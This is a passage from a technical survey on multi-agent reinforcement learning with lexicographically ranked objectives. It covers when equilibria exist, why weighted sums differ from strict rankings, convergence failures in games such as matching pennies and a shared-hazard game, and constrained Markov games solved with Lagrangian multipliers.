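With zero slack, step 2 fails. For example, in matching pennies, Row may use any policy when q is ½ but only one policy at any other value of q. With more than two tiers, the argument works only if every tier except the last has positive slack. In Markov games, the argument needs more work because returns are not linear in the action probabilities, and the closest results are about games with constraints.

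Of the conditions that guarantee an equilibrium, a strict order lacks only continuity. *Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Systems* (Röpke, 2023) summarises results on players that judge their expected payoff vectors by a utility function. Equilibria exist for quasiconcave utilities, which favour averages over extremes, but need not exist for strictly convex ones. A lexicographic order is compatible with averaging in this way, because if two payoff vectors both beat a third, so does any mixture of them. But no continuous utility function can represent it.

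The slack must apply to the whole policy to restore an equilibrium in matching pennies. The value-based learner of Skalse and colleagues applies its tolerance to single actions instead. With a tolerance of 0.1, if Heads and Tails differ by at most 0.1 on tier 1, both pass the filter and the bonus selects Heads. Otherwise only the better one passes. The learner therefore always ends up with one action rather than a mixture, and matching pennies has no stable outcome in which both players always repeat the same action. The policy-based learner, whose constraint applies to expected return, can at least represent the equilibrium probabilities of 0.555 and 0.455.

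### Why a large weight is not the same as a ranking

With a single learner in a finite environment and a fixed starting state, a large enough weight on tier 1 reproduces the strict order. Only finitely many deterministic policies need to be compared, so the weight has to exceed the largest difference between policies on tier 2 divided by the smallest nonzero difference on tier 1. In games, there may be no weight that is large enough.

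Suppose both players in matching pennies maximise w times their tier-1 payoff plus the bonus. Row is indifferent between Heads and Tails when 2w(2q − 1) + 1 = 0, so Column plays Heads with probability q = ½ − 1/(4w). Column's indifference condition gives Row's probability of Heads, p = ½ + 1/(4w). With w = 5, p is 0.55 and q is 0.45. The table compares this weighting with slack.

| Slack on tier 1 | Row, Column play Heads | Weight on tier 1 | Row, Column play Heads |
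|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5550, 0.4550 | 5 | 0.5500, 0.4500 |
| 0.01 | 0.5050, 0.4950 | 50 | 0.5050, 0.4950 |
| 0.001 | 0.5005, 0.4995 | 500 | 0.5005, 0.4995 |

As the slack shrinks or the weight grows, both equilibria approach 50/50, which is not a lexicographic equilibrium. For every finite weight, a small tilt in Column's policy makes Row's loss from playing Heads exactly offset the bonus, and the tilt needed shrinks as the weight grows. Under a strict order, no tilt can balance the two, because even the smallest one makes the loss outweigh the bonus, and with no tilt Row gets the bonus without any loss.

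The limit of such weighted equilibria is always an equilibrium of tier 1 alone, since the bonus becomes negligible as the weight grows, but it may not respect tier 2. A designer who raises the weight step by step and sees the policies converge could easily conclude that the limit is what strictly ranked learners would do, which is wrong in this case.

Turrini similarly uses a "boost factor" that raises the payoff of every goal outcome above that of every other outcome. Equilibria then exist by Nash's theorem. The boost preserves the ranking of guaranteed outcomes but not of gambles, so a player will again accept a slightly lower chance of reaching its goal in return for a large enough payoff.

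### Weaker definitions of stability

Another response is to weaken the definition of equilibrium. *On Game Theory Using Stochastic Tail Orders* (Rass, König and colleagues, 2022) does this for two-player games with payoff matrices ranked by importance. In its "lexicographic Nash equilibrium", a player can still gain in a lower-ranked game by deviating, provided that the opponent has a reply that would make that player worse off in a higher-ranked one. In matching pennies with the bonus, 50/50 play qualifies. Row could switch to Heads for the bonus, but Column could then answer with Tails and cut Row's tier-1 payoff from 0 to −1.

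This makes sense for players that meet repeatedly and think ahead. It is less convincing for learners that simply improve against the others' current policies, because such a learner takes the bonus first and discovers the punishment later. The definition also doesn't require that the opponent would want to carry out the punishment. (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) use the same term for yet another concept, in which the players rank their beliefs rather than their objectives.)

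Rass and colleagues compute their equilibria by linear programming. They find the best payoff a player can guarantee in the most important game, add that guarantee as a constraint, and then optimise the next game. This is stricter than a lexicographic best response, which only has to be good against the opponent's current policy. In matching pennies, only 50/50 guarantees a tier-1 payoff of 0, so the bonus has no effect on the result.

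They also point out that ordinary equilibria do exist if probabilities may be hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers to include infinitely small and infinitely large ones. In matching pennies, putting an infinitely large w into the formula for the weighted game gives an equilibrium where Row plays Heads with a probability infinitesimally above one half and Column with one infinitesimally below. No program can randomise that finely, and no finite amount of data could distinguish the result from 50/50.

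Lin and colleagues define a much more permissive concept that drops the ranking. A *Pareto-Nash equilibrium* is a joint policy in which no agent, by changing its own policy, can improve one of its objectives without worsening another. They prove that every finite Markov game with several rewards per agent and a fixed number of steps has one. To do so, they give each agent's objectives any strictly positive weights and take a Nash equilibrium of the resulting single-reward game. A deviation that improved one objective without worsening the others would raise the agent's weighted sum, which is impossible at a Nash equilibrium. They also prove the converse, that every Pareto-Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium for some choice of positive weights.

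This guarantee comes with a large loss of precision. In matching pennies with the bonus, every joint policy in which Row plays Heads more than half the time and Column less than half is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium. In one of these, Row always plays Heads and Column always plays Tails, so Row loses every round to collect its bonus. No learner that ranks winning first would stay there. The joint policy in which both players play 50/50 is not a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, because each player could collect more bonus without winning less often. It is only what Lin and colleagues call a weak Pareto-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can improve all its objectives at once.

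Every lexicographic equilibrium is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, because a deviation that improves one tier and worsens none would also be better in the lexicographic order. Together with the converse theorem, this means that if such a game has a lexicographic equilibrium, some finite positive weights support it. But the designer doesn't know those weights in advance, and the weighted game may have other equilibria that violate the ranking.

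"Pareto" here also does not mean that the outcome is efficient for the group. Mannion and Rădulescu (2023), in *Comparing utility-based and Pareto-based solution sets in multi-objective normal form games*, study a small game in which both players receive the same two payoffs but value them differently. With certain nonlinear utility functions, for each Nash equilibrium they found, some other joint strategy would have given better payoffs.

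### Games that do have a lexicographic equilibrium

If tier 1 has an equilibrium in which any player that deviated alone would do strictly worse on tier 1, that joint policy is also a lexicographic equilibrium. The lower tiers don't affect this because they only break ties on tier 1, and no such deviation produces a tie. For example, two robots that meet in a corridor and both keep right are in such an equilibrium if any other move by either one raises the risk of a collision.

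An equilibrium also exists if every agent has a dominant policy, as the theorem of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues requires, because the combination of these policies is an equilibrium by definition. Turrini shows that a weaker condition is enough. Suppose we remove every strategy that is strictly worse than another one whatever the other players do, then repeat this in the smaller game. If one strategy per player remains, the combination is the unique equilibrium. In the blind corner example from earlier, once we remove robot B's option of cutting the corner, only A's fastest route survives.

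Players who take turns may not need to randomise. *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives* (Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues, 2020) studies two-player zero-sum games in which only one player moves in each state and chance may affect what follows. The objectives are a ranked list of sets of states to reach or avoid. One player maximises the probabilities of success in lexicographic order and the other minimises them. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that these games are *determined*, meaning that the best result the first player can guarantee equals the lowest result the second can hold it to. Both players have optimal strategies that are deterministic and only need to remember which objectives have already been met or violated. Any two such strategies, one for each player, form an equilibrium. Without the ranking, games of this kind with several targets need not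 be determined.

The algorithm handles one objective at a time and deletes the actions that are not optimal for it, much as a single lexicographic learner does. In one example, this still lets a player keep stepping back to an earlier state. Each step back looks optimal because it does not reduce the chance of reaching the target, but a player that always steps back never gets there. The algorithm therefore also requires the player to reach the states from which it can achieve the higher objectives.

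When players move at the same time, an algorithm can at least check whether a given game has an equilibrium. *Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Lexicographic Preferences* (Gutierrez, Murano and colleagues, 2017) shows how to do this for games that go on forever. Each player's first objective is to visit some set of states infinitely often, and its second is a high average reward. Strategies are deterministic and have finite memory, although a deviating player may use unlimited memory. The algorithm checks for a *strict ε Nash equilibrium*, in which every deviation gives the player less than its current payoff plus ε. The ε applies only to the average reward, so it allows no slack on the first objective.

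The algorithm computes how well each player would do if all the others combined to punish it for deviating. It then searches for an eventually repeating course of play that gives every player more than this, after allowing for ε. The problem is in NP, so a computer can quickly check a correct "yes" once it has the right evidence. The answer can also be "no", as in endlessly repeated matching pennies, where each player could win every round by predicting a deterministic opponent, but they cannot both do so.

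An extended version, *Equilibria for Games with Combined Qualitative and Quantitative Objectives* (Gutierrez, Murano and colleagues, 2021), includes an example with two warehouse robots. Each robot's first objective is to avoid crashing and to unload every item before fetching the next. Its second is to fetch items as often as possible. The robots share a junction, and in one equilibrium they alternate so that each completes a round trip every six steps. Neither could do better without breaking its first objective. If ε is above 1/6, however, standing still forever is also an equilibrium, because neither robot could gain more than 1/6 by starting to work. In this version, designers can state first objectives in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "never crash". Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is then 2ExpTime-complete, so in the worst case the computing time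 grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

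## Do the learners converge when all of them learn at once?

Learners that adapt to one another may never reach a lexicographic equilibrium, even where one exists. The guarantees for a single learner assume that nothing else in the environment is learning. Two small games show what can happen when this assumption fails. One is matching pennies with a bonus, which has no lexicographic equilibrium, and the other is a new game that has two.

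### Circling in matching pennies

Suppose both players in matching pennies ignore the bonus for now and follow their tier-1 gradients, so each shifts its probability of Heads in the direction that raises its own expected payoff. If Row plays Heads with probability p and Column with probability q, Row's expected payoff is 4(p − ½)(q − ½) and Column's is the negative of that. Row's probability therefore changes at speed 4(q − ½) and Column's at speed −4(p − ½). Row moves towards Heads while Column favours Heads, and Column moves away from Heads while Row favours Heads, so the pair (p, q) travels in a circle around (½, ½).

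Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2000), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, analyse every game with two players and two actions in this way. They assume that each player knows the payoffs and sees the other's current probabilities. For each player, they compute how much the advantage of its first action over its second changes when the opponent switches from its second action to its first. The strategies can circle forever only if this number is positive for one player and negative for the other, as in matching pennies, where the numbers are 4 and −4. If the strategies don't circle forever, they converge to a Nash equilibrium. Even when they do, the players' average payoffs converge to the payoffs of a Nash equilibrium.

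Smaller steps don't stop the circling. A step of size η turns the pair of probabilities by roughly 4η radians around the centre and multiplies its distance from the centre by √(1 + 16η²). Skalse and colleagues require learning rates that shrink but have an infinite sum, so the pair still circles infinitely often. The squares of the rates have a finite sum, which stops the distance from growing without limit, but the distance never shrinks as long as neither probability reaches 0 or 1.

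This undermines the policy-based algorithm of Skalse and colleagues, which records the tier-1 level k₁ that it must maintain when optimising later tiers. Until tier 1 has converged, the algorithm resets k₁ to the current level at every step. If Row starts at 75% Heads and Column at 50%, Row's payoff swings between −0.125 and 0.125 twice per lap, and k₁ swings with it. Because this target always equals Row's current level, Row's multiplier falls to zero. This leaves the tier-1 gradient plus a tier-2 gradient with a much smaller learning rate, which amounts to a weighted sum whose weight on tier 1 grows without limit.

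The bonus then does little more than move the centre of the circle. If tier 2 learns at a hundredth of the speed of tier 1, the centre is at 50.25% Heads for Row and 49.75% for Column. Each player collects the bonus about half the time, as it would if it did not value the bonus.

A program needs to test whether tier 1 has converged, and the test may give the wrong answer. If Row's program freezes k₁ at the peak of 0.125, Row can't sustain that payoff against an opponent that adapts. Its average payoff over a lap is roughly zero, so it misses the target by about 0.125 − τ on average and the multiplier grows forever.

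### A game with a shared hazard

Learners can also fail to settle when they agree on tier 1 and stable outcomes exist. In a worked example, the *shared-hazard game*, agents A and B each choose to be careful or to cut corners. On tier 1, both agents get 1 unless both cut corners, in which case both get 0. On tier 2, an agent gets 1 for cutting corners.

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
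| A is careful | A (1, 0), B (1, 0) | A (1, 0), B (1, 1) |
| A cuts corners | A (1, 1), B (1, 0) | A (0, 1), B (0, 1) |

If the other agent is always careful, cutting corners does not worsen the tier 1 outcome, so it is the lexicographic best response. If the other agent cuts corners with any positive probability, the best response is to be careful. The game therefore has exactly two lexicographic equilibria, and in each, one agent cuts corners and the other is careful.

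If neither agent has any slack and both start out careful, updating at the same moment makes them cycle forever. Each finds that cutting is harmless, so both switch to it. Both then find that cutting is disastrous and switch back. They fail on their shared first objective in half of all rounds, although neither ever chooses an action that looks worse on tier 1.

The learners converge if they take turns updating. If both start careful and A updates first, A switches to cutting, and B then has a reason to stay careful. If both start by cutting, the first to update becomes the careful one. The order of updates therefore determines which learner gets the tier-2 reward.

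Gradient learners do better here than in matching pennies. The agent that starts out cutting corners more often ends up as the only one that does. Let a and b be the probabilities that A and B cut corners. Both have a tier-1 payoff of 1 − ab, so A lowers a at speed b and B lowers b at speed a, which leaves a² − b² unchanged. From a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, they reach b = 0 and a = √0.11 ≈ 0.33. A can then raise a to 1 for the tier-2 reward without lowering its tier-1 payoff, but B can't raise b without lowering its own.

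Only agents that start exactly alike reach a = b = 0 together, and the problem returns at that point. Neither agent has a tier-1 gradient there, so a method that projects gradients detects no conflict, and both agents step towards cutting corners. Either step would be harmless on its own, but if both agents raise their probability of cutting corners to 0.1, they both do so in 1% of rounds.

### Exploration, tolerance and old experience

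The tier-1 gap between A's two actions equals the probability that B cuts corners. Value-based learners also have to explore, so this probability can be small but nonzero. If B is careful except that it picks a random action with probability e, it cuts corners with probability e/2, and A loses e/2 on tier 1 by cutting corners. The convergence proof needs a tolerance smaller than the smallest nonzero gap, but this gap shrinks towards zero as B explores less, so no fixed tolerance stays below it.

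With a tolerance of 0.01, the filter excludes cutting until e falls to 0.02. If both agents follow the same exploration schedule and estimate the values correctly, they switch to cutting at the same time. The gap then jumps to nearly 1, and both go back to being careful. The proof also requires exploration to fade to zero, so the gap will eventually fall below any fixed positive tolerance. With a tolerance of zero, both agents stay careful for as long as both explore, and neither gets a tier-2 reward that one of them could have had with almost no tier-1 loss.

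Real learners estimate these values from samples, and their memory matters as much as their tolerance. With a constant learning rate of 0.1 and the same tolerance of 0.01, one failure lowers the tier-1 estimate for cutting from 1 to 0.9, far below the cut-off of 0.99. If a run of failures lowers it to 0, the agent needs 44 successful tries before cutting passes the filter again. A careful agent cuts only when it explores, which at e = 0.01 means one try in 200 rounds, so recovery takes about 8,800 rounds. By then, chance will usually have let one agent recover before the other. But that agent can keep cutting only until the other also cuts while exploring, on average 200 rounds later, and that single failure makes it careful again. Such agents would be careful nearly all the time, so the endless alternation is a worst case and not the expected outcome.

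The proof requires learning rates that shrink, which make the learners' memory much longer. Suppose A averages all its experience, its first 1,000 attempts to cut corners failed, and B has since become permanently careful. A then needs 99,000 successful attempts before its recorded failure rate falls to 1%.

Training on recorded data, as in *LexiSafe*, removes exploration, but the agents' learned behaviour can still be unsafe in combination. If all the recordings come from periods when the other agents were careful, each agent correctly learns that cutting corners was safe, and after training they all cut corners at once.

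### When joint learning does settle

Convergence is easiest when every agent has a dominant policy, because no agent's best policy then changes as the others learn. It is also enough for one agent to settle first. Singh and colleagues show that if a player's advantage from one action doesn't depend on its opponent, a gradient learner moves steadily to that action, after which the opponent faces a fixed problem and settles too. The same happens in the blind corner, where robot B settles first.

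A shared top tier also helps, provided that the lower tier has the right form. Miller and Mitra (2022), in *Multi-agent motion planning using differential games with lexicographic preferences*, study vehicles that first minimise a symmetric collision cost and then a personal cost. The personal cost is the vehicle's own driving cost minus those of the others, as in a race. When one vehicle changes its trajectory, the others' driving costs stay the same, so the change improves its position exactly when it improves the pair

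(total collision cost over all pairs of vehicles, sum of all driving costs)

in lexicographic order. A function with this property is an *ordinal potential*. If the vehicles take turns, every improvement moves the potential in the same direction, so they can't return to an earlier state. Miller and Mitra show that best responses in turn reach an approximate equilibrium after finitely many steps. Their planner found one for a handful of vehicles in under 10 seconds.

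The shared-hazard game has such a potential, namely the shared tier-1 payoff followed by the number of agents that cut corners. The parking-bay game from the previous section does not, because one robot's tier-2 reward depends on where the other parks. The two robots in that game keep switching bays forever, even if they take turns learning.

Miller and Mitra's planner is given every agent's costs and does no learning. Lercher and colleagues relax the assumption of known costs with a distributed best-response protocol for ships, which don't have to reveal their private objectives to one another.

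Independent learners have nobody to assign them turns, but randomness can also lead them to switch policies one at a time. In Arslan and Yüksel's *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (2015), an agent that could do better keeps its old policy with some probability, called *inertia*, and otherwise switches to a best reply. With an inertia of 0.2, two careful agents in the shared-hazard game both switch with probability 0.64 and both stay with probability 0.04. Exactly one switches with probability 0.32, which puts them at an equilibrium. This takes about three rounds on average.

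The method works in any *weakly acyclic* game, meaning that from any deterministic joint policy, some sequence of strict best replies leads to an equilibrium. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games* (2021) explains that if the agents need at most L such replies, they have at least a fixed positive chance of reaching an equilibrium in every L rounds. They therefore eventually reach one with probability one, even if the game also contains cycles. According to *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019), every game in which all agents have the same reward is weakly acyclic. These results are about single rewards, but the argument carries over to lexicographic best replies because it only uses comparisons between policies. The ranked game itself must still be weakly acyclic, and the parking game fails this condition even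 though its tier 1 alone meets it.

Agents also need time to find their best replies. In *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (2023), each agent keeps its policy fixed, apart from exploration, for a long phase of random length before updating it, so the others face a nearly constant environment in the meantime. The simulated game had two players who should choose the same action in one state and different actions in the other. If they get a state wrong, each has a reason to switch, but if both switch, they are wrong again. With phases of 5,000 to 15,000 steps and an inertia of 0.2, over 98% of runs were at an equilibrium after about 40,000 steps. For ranked objectives, the tolerance would also have to exceed the risk that comes from exploration alone. This is easy in the shared-hazard game, where the gap is e/2 when the other agent is careful and 1 − e/2 when it cuts corners, so almost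 any tolerance between those values works.

The remaining option is to let one agent learn much more slowly than the other, so that the fast agent always has time to find its best response. In the shared-hazard game, the fast agent is careful if the slow agent cuts corners and cuts corners if the slow agent is careful. In both cases the slow agent has no reason to change. In matching pennies, if Row is the slow agent and favours Heads even slightly, Column plays Tails and Row drifts back towards 50/50. Row's policy converges there, but Column keeps flipping between its two actions.

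Making agents learn at separate speeds is harder with ranked objectives, because each agent already needs several learning rates. Rates of the form t⁻ᵃ, where t is the number of steps so far, meet the usual conditions only if a is above ½ and at most 1. A learner with two tiers needs four rates, for its critics, its tier-1 policy update, its multiplier and its tier-2 policy update. If the four exponents are evenly spaced, neighbouring rates differ by a factor of about 5.6 after a million steps. Two such learners need eight rates, and the factor falls to 2.4, which is hardly enough for one agent to treat the other as constant. The designer must also choose how to interleave the two agents' rates. If both agents must finish tier 1 before either starts tier 2, they never reach tier 2 in matching pennies.

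### What Almanac proves

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hammond, Abate and colleagues, 2021) gives a convergence theorem for Almanac, a multi-agent algorithm with a lexicographic component. Almanac trains a team to satisfy several requirements, each written in temporal logic. The requirements are not ranked, and the team maximises a weighted sum of the probabilities of satisfying them, so a large gain on one can make up for a loss on another.

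The temporal logic objectives don't depend on how long the agents take, so Almanac adds a "hasty" objective that favours speed and ranks it lexicographically below the weighted sum. Each agent finds the update directions that are best for the weighted sum, then uses the hasty objective to choose among them. If only one direction is best, the hasty objective has no influence on that update.

Hammond and colleagues prove that Almanac converges to within an approximation error of an optimum of the weighted sum. If each agent stores only its own policy, the optimum may be local, meaning no agent can improve the sum by changing its policy alone. If every agent stores the whole joint policy and they share a source of random numbers, the optimum is global. The second version needs more resources and is close to having a single learner control every agent.

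Learning rates are again separated by task, with the critics learning fastest, followed by the update directions for the weighted sum, then those for speed, and finally the multipliers. The policies change only in an outer loop, after the update directions have converged. All agents value the same weighted sum, so they can't have opposing goals as the players in matching pennies do. The theorem covers only shared objectives, and its guarantee applies to the weighted sum, not to the lower-priority speed objective.

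In preliminary tests, Hammond and colleagues ran Almanac for 5,000 episodes on random games with up to five agents and compared the results with exact solutions. The average error in the weighted sum of satisfaction probabilities was between 0.01 and 0.54, and most often between 0.1 and 0.3. If the weights add up to one, an error of 0.2 corresponds to 20 percentage points.

### A limit on independent learning

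When the agents' interests conflict, we can't expect a general guarantee that they converge. In *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) ask whether independent learners can all keep their *regret* low, where regret is the gap between what a learner earned and what the best fixed policy would have earned against the same opponents. In one-state games, efficient algorithms bring the average regret to zero, and if every agent uses one, average play approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, which is a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium.

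Foster and colleagues prove that this doesn't extend to Markov games. With two players whose policies depend only on the current state, no polynomial-time algorithm can keep regret low in every game. With three players, this holds even if policies can use the whole history. Both results assume that finding a Nash equilibrium is intractable, as most experts believe. Even without that assumption, if the learners must also discover the rules of the game, the number of episodes they need grows exponentially with the number of players. The same limits apply to a central controller that chooses an independent policy for each player. The proofs show that any method that kept regret low could also be used to find approximate Nash equilibria.

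An ordinary game is a ranked game whose lower tiers are constant, so these results also apply to lexicographic learners on tier 1. But they are worst-case results over all games, so they don't rule out fast learning when the agents share the top-tier objective or have dominant policies.

Lower tiers can make low regret impossible even in a one-state game where low regret on tier 1 is easy. Suppose that both players in matching pennies get a tier-2 bonus whenever they play Heads, and that both have almost no average regret on tier 1. Then both must have played Heads about half the time. If Row had favoured one side, Column could have won overall by always playing the best reply, so Column must have won overall to have almost no regret. But then Row would have had regret, because some fixed action would at least have broken even. Since Column played Heads about half the time, Row could have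 always played Heads, done almost as well on tier 1, and collected the whole bonus instead of half. The same reasoning applies to Column, so if both players have low regret on tier 1, both have high regret on tier 2, however much computing power they use.

### Weighted sums and temporal objectives

Some recent convergence results avoid the problem by giving each agent a single number to maximise. Lin and colleagues assume that the designer fixes the weights on all objectives in advance, so the agents only have to learn one ordinary Markov game. To get within ε of a weak Pareto-Nash equilibrium, their algorithm needs on the order of H⁴S²A/ε² episodes, where H is the episode length, S the number of states and A the number of joint actions. This bound covers data but not computing time, because the algorithm relies on an exact solver for Nash equilibria.

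Such a solver may return an outcome that violates the ranking. In the shared-hazard game with a weight of 10 on tier 1 and 1 on tier 2, both lexicographic equilibria remain, but there is also a third equilibrium in which each agent cuts corners one time in ten. Both agents then cut corners at the same time in 1% of rounds, which no strictly ranked learner would accept.

In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) give each agent its own temporal objective, such as reaching a target without ever colliding, and a required probability of achieving it. The agent's payoff is its probability of success. They analyse Nash-Q, an algorithm that estimates the value of every joint action. It treats each state as a one-shot game and uses the payoffs at one of that game's equilibria as the state's value.

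There is a proof that in games with a limited number of steps, Nash-Q's values converge and the gain from deviating goes to zero. One condition is that the payoffs of the selected equilibrium vary continuously with the estimated payoffs of the one-shot game. Otherwise, a small error in those estimates could make the algorithm pick an equilibrium with very different payoffs.

This condition fails in the shared-hazard game when payoffs are ranked. If the estimates are correct, one agent cuts corners and gets 1 on tier 2. If they put the tier-1 payoff for cutting corners alone at 0.999 instead of 1, being careful becomes the only best choice for both agents, and neither gets the tier-2 reward. A smaller underestimate has the same effect, so more data alone doesn't help.

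Adalat and colleagues also point out that an equilibrium may leave an agent below its required probability. Their algorithm selects equilibria by total payoff, so one agent's high chance of success can offset another's low chance. A designer who turns a tier into a threshold should therefore check separately that each agent meets it.

In experiments by Adalat and colleagues, Nash-Q finished only on a small matrix game and timed out after 96 hours on everything else. The independent learners they tried have no general guarantee of convergence, but some came close to equilibrium in practice. For each of eight benchmarks, the researchers took the learner that had produced the most successful single agent, then trained each agent further while the others stayed fixed. The agents' combined gain in success probability was below 0.05 on seven benchmarks and 0.206 on the eighth, where agents harvest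 apples from a common and can zap one another.

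## What do methods for constrained multi-agent learning add?

There is far more theory and software for a close relative of ranked objectives, in which each agent maximises a reward while keeping a cost within a fixed limit. In a *constrained Markov game*, an agent that faces the policies σ of the others solves this problem:

maximise J₂(π, σ) subject to C(π, σ) ≤ c

Here C is the agent's expected cost, such as its risk of a collision, and c is the limit on that cost, which the designer chooses before training. If the tier 1 objective is to minimise C, a lexicographic learner with slack ε solves the same problem, but its limit is the lowest cost it can reach against σ, plus ε. A *constrained equilibrium* is a joint policy in which every agent is within its limit and no agent can raise its reward by switching to another policy within that limit.

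### A fixed limit and a moving one

Suppose B cuts the blind corner on every trip, so A's risk is 12% for Fast, 4% for Slow and 2% for Detour. With a fixed limit of 10%, A goes Fast on three trips in four and Slow on the rest. Its risk is then 10%, although it could reduce this to 2% by always taking Detour. Allowing a slack of 3 points above that minimum would limit A's risk to 5%, so A would go Fast on only one trip in eight.

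A cannot reduce its risk to 1% against this B, so the constrained problem has no solution. A Lagrangian learner ends up on the detour, as a ranked learner with a threshold of 1% would, but it does so because its multiplier keeps rising. If the multiplier rises by 0.1 per trip for each point of excess risk, it reaches 1,000 after 10,000 trips. Now suppose B improves and cuts the corner on only one trip in ten. Slow then carries a risk of 0.4%, well within the limit, but A won't switch to it until the multiplier has fallen to 100, which takes another 11,250 trips.

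*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) caps each agent's multiplier at a maximum value. The cap shortens the delay, but an agent that cannot meet its constraint for a long time ends up maximising a weighted sum with the cap as the weight.

### Private and common limits

A limit is *coupled* if whether an agent meets it depends on what the others do. With a limit of 5%, A may take any route while B keeps to its side, but if B cuts the corner on every trip, A can no longer always go Fast. This shrinks A's feasible set, and B has no incentive to avoid it because the limit applies only to A. If both robots are subject to the same limit on the same cost, neither may make a change that breaks it.

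Altman and Shwartz proved in 2000 that Markov games with private limits have a constrained equilibrium if every agent can get strictly inside its own limits whatever the others do. Ni, Maddux and Kamgarpour (2025), in *On characterization and existence of constrained correlated equilibria in Markov games*, call this requirement the strong Slater condition. They consider it unrealistic for traffic because each vehicle would have to be able to avoid collisions however the others drove.

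Without the condition, an equilibrium may not exist. In an example by Ni and colleagues, two players each choose action 1 or 2, and both get a reward of 1 if player 1 chooses 1 and player 2 chooses 2. Player 1's constraint requires both to choose action 1 at least half the time. Player 2's constraint requires the rewarded combination to occur at least a third of the time. Whenever a joint policy meets both constraints, player 2 can earn more by always choosing 2. Player 2 still meets its own constraint, but player 1 can no longer meet its constraint, so no joint policy is stable.

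The game does have a stable outcome if the players rank these objectives instead. When player 2 always chooses 2, the players never both choose 1, so player 1's actions tie on tier 1 and it chooses action 1 for the reward. Player 2 already does as well as it can on all its objectives. The outcome is stable because a lexicographic learner always has some permitted policy, even when it cannot achieve its first objective at all, as player 1 cannot here.

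Under common limits, a weaker condition is enough for an equilibrium to exist, at least if the agents can coordinate their random choices. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a trusted device, such as a traffic light, draws a joint action and tells each agent only its own part, and no agent can gain by disobeying. Ni and colleagues prove that a constrained version exists under common limits even in some games where no agent can get strictly inside those limits. They leave open whether a similar condition is enough for a constrained Nash equilibrium, in which the agents randomise independently. Their proof relies on the set of feasible joint behaviours being convex, which is generally not true when policies are independent.

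The shared-hazard game shows why convexity matters. Suppose both agents may cut corners together in at most 1% of rounds. A may then always cut corners if B does so in only 1% of rounds, or the other way round. But if the agents each average their own policies from these two arrangements, each cuts corners about half the time, and they do so together in about 25% of rounds. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) studies one-shot games where each player's constraint need only be concave in that player's own strategy. The hazard meets this requirement because its probability is linear in each agent's own probability of cutting corners.

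### Two robots with multipliers

Lagrangian methods give each agent its own multiplier. Write J_A for A's expected reward, C_A for its expected cost and c_A for its limit. A then repeats two updates, and B does the same with its own quantities:

- π_A ← the policy π that maximises J_A(π, π_B) − λ_A · (C_A(π, π_B) − c_A)
- λ_A ← max(0, λ_A + η · (C_A(π_A, π_B) − c_A))

In practice, the first update is usually a few gradient steps.

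Suppose two robots share a corridor. Each adds 1 percentage point to the risk of a collision if it drives Slow and 4 points if it drives Fast, which saves it 10 seconds. A shared constraint caps the total risk at 6 points. Driving Fast saves 10 seconds but adds 3 more points of risk than driving Slow, so a robot prefers Fast while its multiplier is below 10/3, or about 3.33. The table shows what happens when both multipliers start at zero and η is 0.5.

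| Round | Multipliers | Both robots drive | Total risk | New multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fast | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | Fast | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | Fast | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | Fast | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | Slow | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | Fast | 8 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | Fast | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | Slow | 2 | 2 |

From then on, the robots repeat rounds 6 to 8. Their average risk over those three rounds is exactly 6 points, but they exceed the limit in two of them. With η at 0.05, the multipliers stay between 3.2 and 3.4 and appear to have converged, but the robots still switch between Fast and Slow in the same pattern.

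The multipliers' starting values also matter. Suppose A's multiplier starts at 0 and B's at 1. Both receive the same correction in every round, so the difference never closes. A ends up driving Fast in every round and B in only one of three. Over three rounds, the total risk is 5, 5 and 8 points, which again averages 6. Any division in which the two probabilities of driving Fast add up to 4/3 is a constrained equilibrium, so the limit doesn't determine who has to slow down.

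Without the limit, both robots would always drive Fast, so none of these divisions would be stable. In *Constrained Correlated Equilibria*, Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues (2023) likewise show that a constrained correlated equilibrium need not be an ordinary correlated equilibrium. Limits can therefore create equilibria, whereas adding a lower tier can only remove them.

### When no multiplier is right

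Lagrangian methods rely on *strong duality*, which means that the best reward within the limit equals the lowest value that the best penalised reward can take as the multiplier varies. Strong duality holds for a single constrained learner, which may randomise. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) shows that it can fail for two agents even if they have the same reward.

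Their two agents each choose action 1 or 2. The table gives the reward for both. The cost is 1 if both choose action 2 and 0 otherwise, and the expected cost must not exceed ½.

| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Agent 1 plays 2 | 2 | 4 |

If the agents randomise independently, their best reward is 3.09, which they get when each plays 2 with probability √½, or about 0.71. The value of the penalised problem is lowest, at 3.5, when the multiplier is 1. At that multiplier, both agents playing 1 and both playing 2 are equally good solutions. A method that solves this problem may return either one, and if both agents play 2, they break the limit in every round.

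The figure of 3.5 is what the agents would earn if they tossed one coin together and both played 1 on heads and 2 on tails. Their cost would be exactly ½. Without a shared coin, they earn 0.41 less. Alatur and colleagues explain the failure by noting that the penalised problem in effect treats the team as a single learner that chooses joint actions, and its solution may not split into independent policies. If a designer lets the multiplier swing around 1 and then averages each agent's policies separately, both agents play 50/50 and earn only 2.75, less than if they had never tried action 2.

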